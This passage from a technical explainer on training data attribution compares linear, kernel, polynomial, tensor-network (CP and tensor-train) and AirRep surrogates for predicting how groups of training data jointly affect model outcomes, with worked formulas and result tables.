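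gₖ − (1 − p) Σⱼ Hₖⱼ + ½(1 − 2p) Hₖₖ

The slope gₖ is the first-order influence of the task. The other two terms add up to the gap between the linear surrogate and influence functions, and the size of this gap depends on p. For two complementary tasks with v = z₁z₂, both slopes and H₁₂ are 1, so each task's coefficient is 1 − (1 − p) = p. With random halves, p = 1/2, so the linear surrogate gives each task half of its influence.

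To check the agreement, the researchers trained logistic regressions on 455 medical records and compared the scores from the linear surrogate and from influence functions with exact leave-one-out effects. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.97, respectively. But each subset contained 430 of the 455 records, so the fraction left out, 1 − p, was only about 0.055, and the two kinds of scores would have been similar even with moderate interactions.

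### How much the kernel helps

The main experiments compare each surrogate's predictions with actual outcomes by rank correlation, averaged over five runs:

| Setting | Units | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, small transformer | 25 blocks of examples | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Quadratic formula modulo 97, small transformer | 25 blocks of examples | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
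| Sentiment of film reviews, Qwen3-8B | 50 example prompts | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, Qwen3-8B | 50 example prompts | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
| Simulated robot tasks | 10 tasks | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The kernel surrogate had the higher average every time, but the gain was more than twice the larger standard deviation only on the coin-flip puzzles. The two language-model settings involve no training. Their units are worked examples in the prompt of a fixed model, and the outcome is the loss on a question that follows them.

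The arithmetic experiments used 40 subsets for fitting, each with about 90% of the blocks. Only 1% of such subsets are missing both blocks of a given pair, so about two thirds of the pairs were never removed together in the fitting data. For those pairs, the kernel can only estimate the joint effect from similar subsets.

Another experiment on the quadratic formula suggests that training can make outcomes less additive. With ordinary gradient descent, the loss became more sharply curved during training, and the linear surrogate's rank correlation fell to 0.01. With two optimisers that favour flatter minima, the linear surrogate's accuracy stayed roughly constant. The kernel surrogate worked with all three optimisers. This curvature is in the model's parameters, whereas the formula above concerns curvature in the task weights, so the experiment supports the theory only indirectly.

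### Interaction degree and tensor rank

Polynomials limit how many groups can interact at once. The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues instead limit the number of different interaction patterns, each of which may involve any number of groups. These surrogates treat the outcomes of all 2ᵈ subsets as one table with d dimensions and assume that a small set of numbers can generate it.

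One version, the CP form, writes the outcome as a sum of R products, with one factor for each group:

v(S) = Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣ_d + βᵣ_d z_d)

A CP surrogate of rank R has 2dR parameters. The CP rank of v is the smallest R for which the surrogate reproduces v exactly. The product z₁z₂…z_d, which is nonzero only when every group is present, has degree d but a CP rank of 1.

When each question needs a fixed set of groups, the interaction degree of the average accuracy is the size of the largest set. Theorem 1 of the paper also bounds the CP rank, which is at most the number of questions m, and exactly m if the sets don't overlap. For example, if one question needs groups 1 to 4 and another needs groups 5 to 8, then

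v = ½z₁z₂z₃z₄ + ½z₅z₆z₇z₈

The degree is 4 and the rank is 2, so the CP form needs 32 parameters, while a full degree-4 polynomial in eight groups has 163 coefficients. Longer chains of reasoning raise the degree but not the bound on the rank.

More questions can raise the rank, however. If each of 24 questions depends on a different group, the outcome is additive and has degree 1, but its CP rank is 24 by the same theorem. A sum of two products can approximate an additive function arbitrarily closely, but only with huge coefficients that almost cancel. Low rank is therefore a different assumption from low degree, and is weaker only for some outcomes.

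Redundancy raises the CP rank too. The fact-finding example with three interchangeable groups per fact has four products:

v = 1 − A − B + AB, with A = (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃) and B = (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)

Each further fact with interchangeable groups doubles the number of products, so ten such facts would need 1,024.

The tensor-train form handles this better. Each group has two small matrices, one for when the group is in the subset and one for when it is out, and the prediction is the product of the chosen matrices in a fixed order. The running product is a list of at most r numbers, where r is the tensor-train rank, and it summarizes which of the groups so far are in the subset.

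In the earlier example, a question needs one group from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}. After group 1, the memory must record whether that group was present, which takes two numbers. After group 2, it only has to record whether the first pair is covered, which takes one. The same happens for groups 3 and 4, so a rank of 2 is enough, even with more pairs or larger sets of alternatives.

The rank depends on the order of the groups. If the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the memory must distinguish all four combinations of groups 1 and 3 before reaching their alternatives, so the rank is 4. Choosing a good order requires some idea of which groups are redundant.

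### Predictions for 24 groups

Heidari and colleagues designed their main task to contain strong interactions. It uses the chained additions described earlier, with 24 training groups and ten kinds of question. Each question requires two relations, and the model can learn each relation from three interchangeable groups. The outcome is the log-probability of the correct final answer.

For each random seed, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on up to 1,024 random subsets and reserved a fifth of them for choosing settings such as the rank. They tested the surrogates on another 256 subsets. All the surrogates, including the linear one, also got a correction for the number of groups in the subset. The prediction errors below are shares of the variance, so 0 is perfect. The last column concerns a different test, in which every group that teaches one relation is absent from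 the full training set. It gives the typical error of the predicted change in log-probability, using the surrogates fitted with 1,024 subsets:

| Surrogate | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Degree-3 polynomial | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
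| Degree-3 polynomial with few terms | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP form | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |
| Hierarchical Tucker (a tree-shaped network) | 0.850 | 0.766 | 3.39 |

With 512 subsets, the CP form and the tensor train predicted better than every polynomial and kernel did with 1,024. The linear surrogate hardly improved with more data. Its error of 0.669 is close to the 0.60 calculated above for the idealised version of this task, so most of that error comes from interactions. The degree-3 polynomial could in theory reach an error of about 0.03, but it reached only 0.342 because it has too many coefficients to estimate from the data.

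Surrogates that predicted random subsets well did not always predict removals from the full set well. The sparse degree-3 polynomial was nearly as accurate as the kernel on random subsets but had the largest error on joint removal, even larger than that of a surrogate that uses only the number of remaining groups. Random halves contain about 12 of the 24 groups, while a joint removal leaves 21, and high-degree polynomials can be very inaccurate outside the range of their data. The tensor train did best, but its error of 1.40 in log-probability still corresponds to a factor of about four in the probability of the right answer.

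The tensor train also had an advantage that would often be missing in practice. The researchers knew which groups taught which relation and used this to propose an order. They then used validation data to choose between that order and a shuffled one. A compact form helps only if it suits the outcome and the fitting succeeds. The tree-shaped network, for example, did worse than the linear surrogate.

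On a related task with 12 groups, Heidari and colleagues tried to find the sets of three groups that teach all the relations a question needs. Only 8 of the 220 possible triples qualify for each question. They ranked the triples by predicted interaction size and measured average precision, which is 1 if all the right triples come first. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.76 and the degree-3 polynomial 0.32, but the polynomial scored higher with 48 or 64. The RBF kernel scored only 0.09 with 160 subsets, which fits the fact that it treats all triples equally.

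More accurate predictions did not always lead to better data selection. When each surrogate was used to pick the best three of the 24 groups for each of ten kinds of question, the degree-3 polynomial and the kernel each found a complete set for all ten. The tensor train found one for eight, the same as the linear surrogate, although the tensor train's predictions were far more accurate on average. This test used one random seed.

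### Fine-tuned language models

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. In one experiment, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on documents that link people to sports and kinds of music. The documents formed ten removable groups, one for the sport and one for the music in each of five associations, so 1,024 subsets were possible. The researchers fine-tuned on 88 of them.

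On held-out subsets, the linear surrogate explained 0.579 of the variance, a degree-2 polynomial 0.565 and a CP form of rank five 0.668. Averaging several CP fits of different ranks raised this to 0.734. The standard deviations over 15 ways of splitting the subsets were between 0.05 and 0.11. All the splits reuse the same 88 subsets, so these deviations don't show how much the results would vary with new training runs. The degree-2 polynomial may have done no better than the linear surrogate because it has 56 coefficients to estimate from fewer than 88 outcomes.

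For AG News, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, there was little to gain. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups, for six sizes of adapter and three seeds, or 4,608 runs in total. This gave them exact Shapley and Banzhaf values to compare with estimates from half of the subsets:

| Estimate from 128 subsets | Error in Banzhaf values | Error in Shapley values |
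|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | 0.170 | 0.356 |
| RBF kernel | 0.172 | 0.337 |
| Tensor train | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values directly) | | 0.123 |

The tensor train was slightly better than the other surrogates, but a method designed for Shapley values had less than half the tensor train's error. In the combined results for different numbers of subsets, polynomials and the RBF kernel did better than the tensor surrogates for every adapter size. The groups differed in features such as document length, duplication and wrong labels, and the task did not require the model to chain facts together.

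### Turning a surrogate back into scores

A surrogate with interactions can be used to score each group, for example by its Shapley value, but adding up those scores discards the interactions. Heidari and colleagues measured this loss on an eight-group version of their addition task. The RBF kernel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcomes, while the sums of its Shapley values had a correlation of 0.39. For the tensor train, the figures were 0.70 and 0.36. A linear datamodeling score computed from the Shapley values would therefore make the surrogates look much worse than they are.

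The kernel paper's test of choosing examples for a prompt has the same limitation. It scores each example by the surrogate's average prediction over the subsets that contain it, then takes the four with the highest scores. On the coin-flip puzzles, the loss was 0.02 with this method and 0.05 with the linear surrogate, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both. A search over whole sets of four could have used the predicted interactions directly.

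### Learning to pool a group

The surrogates described so far must be refitted for each new set of training data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained a model called AirRep to predict a group's effect from the text of its examples, so it can score data it was not trained on.

AirRep uses a small text encoder to turn each training example and each test example into a list of 384 numbers. The inner product of the two lists is the individual score aᵢ of training example i for that test example. A group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores:

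Σ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(|aᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|aⱼ|)

This weighting is a form of attention in which members with strong positive or negative scores count for more. If three examples have scores of 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the group's score is about 2.7, compared with a plain average of 1.

The formula is non-additive because each member's weight depends on the others, but it can represent only some kinds of interaction. Two copies of an example with a score of 3 have a group score of 3, the same as one copy, which is right for perfectly redundant examples. But two unrelated examples with scores of 3 also have a group score of 3, because the weights depend on how each example relates to the test example, not on how the examples relate to each other. Two complementary examples that each score 0 alone have a group score of 0. The pooled score also doesn't grow with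 group size, so it is suited to comparing groups of equal size.

To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the loss on held-out examples. AirRep learned to predict which of two subsets gives the lower loss on a given example. They gave no weight to pairs of subsets with nearly equal losses, since noise could easily reverse their order.

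The test used four instruction datasets that were not part of AirRep's training, with 100 random subsets of each. The table compares its linear datamodeling scores with those of LoGra, an influence-function method for language models that adds up individual scores:

| Test data | LoGra | AirRep |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| Alpaca | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| Tulu | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.268 | 0.461 |
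| Average | 0.185 | 0.262 |

Most of AirRep's improvement over an ordinary text encoder came from training the encoder. The untrained encoder scored 0.077 on average. Training with a plain average over the group raised the score to 0.198, and adding attention raised it to 0.262. For groups of equal size, a plain average is an additive predictor, so the gain from attention is the best evidence that non-additive pooling helps. Part of that gain may come from better individual scores, though, because Sun and colleagues found that training with attention also improved the encoder. Adding the same attention formula to LoGra without training barely helped.

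### Retraining, assumptions and single examples

The surrogates differ in how much retraining they need and in what they assume about the interactions they haven't measured:

| Surrogate | Retraining | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Hundreds to thousands of models for 24 groups, more for higher degrees | No interaction involves more than a few groups |
| RBF kernel | Similar, or none if the linear approximation is accurate | Subsets that differ in few groups have similar outcomes |
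| CP form or tensor train | Hundreds of models in the tests above | Few distinct patterns of interaction and, for the tensor train, a suitable order |
| AirRep | 10,000 short fine-tuning runs, once | A group's effect is a weighted average of individual scores |

AirRep's up-front computation is worthwhile when there is a lot of data to score. Sun and colleagues compared LoGra, using a reduced gradient size, with a smaller version of AirRep that was trained on about 100,000 examples and is roughly as accurate. Including training, both methods need 5.6 GPU-hours to score about 475,000 examples. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could score more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. AirRep also worked for larger models than the one it was trained on, up to 7 billion parameters, without new fine-tuning runs.

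It is also the only one of these surrogates that applies directly to single examples, by treating each as a group of one. For data selection, Sun and colleagues scored examples this way and picked the top 1,000 for each task, so they did not use the attention formula to make the selection.

For the other surrogates, the counting problem returns when the units are single examples. Heidari and colleagues tested surrogates on 500 worked examples, with each subset consisting of four examples placed in a fixed language model's prompt. The 800 subsets used for fitting contain at most 4,800 of the 124,750 possible pairs, so most pairs never appeared together in the fitting data. On school mathematics problems, the typical prediction error was 0.285 for the linear surrogate, 0.276 for the tensor train and 0.265 for the RBF kernel. A real training set has far more than 500 examples, and evaluating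 each subset would require training a model instead of writing a prompt.
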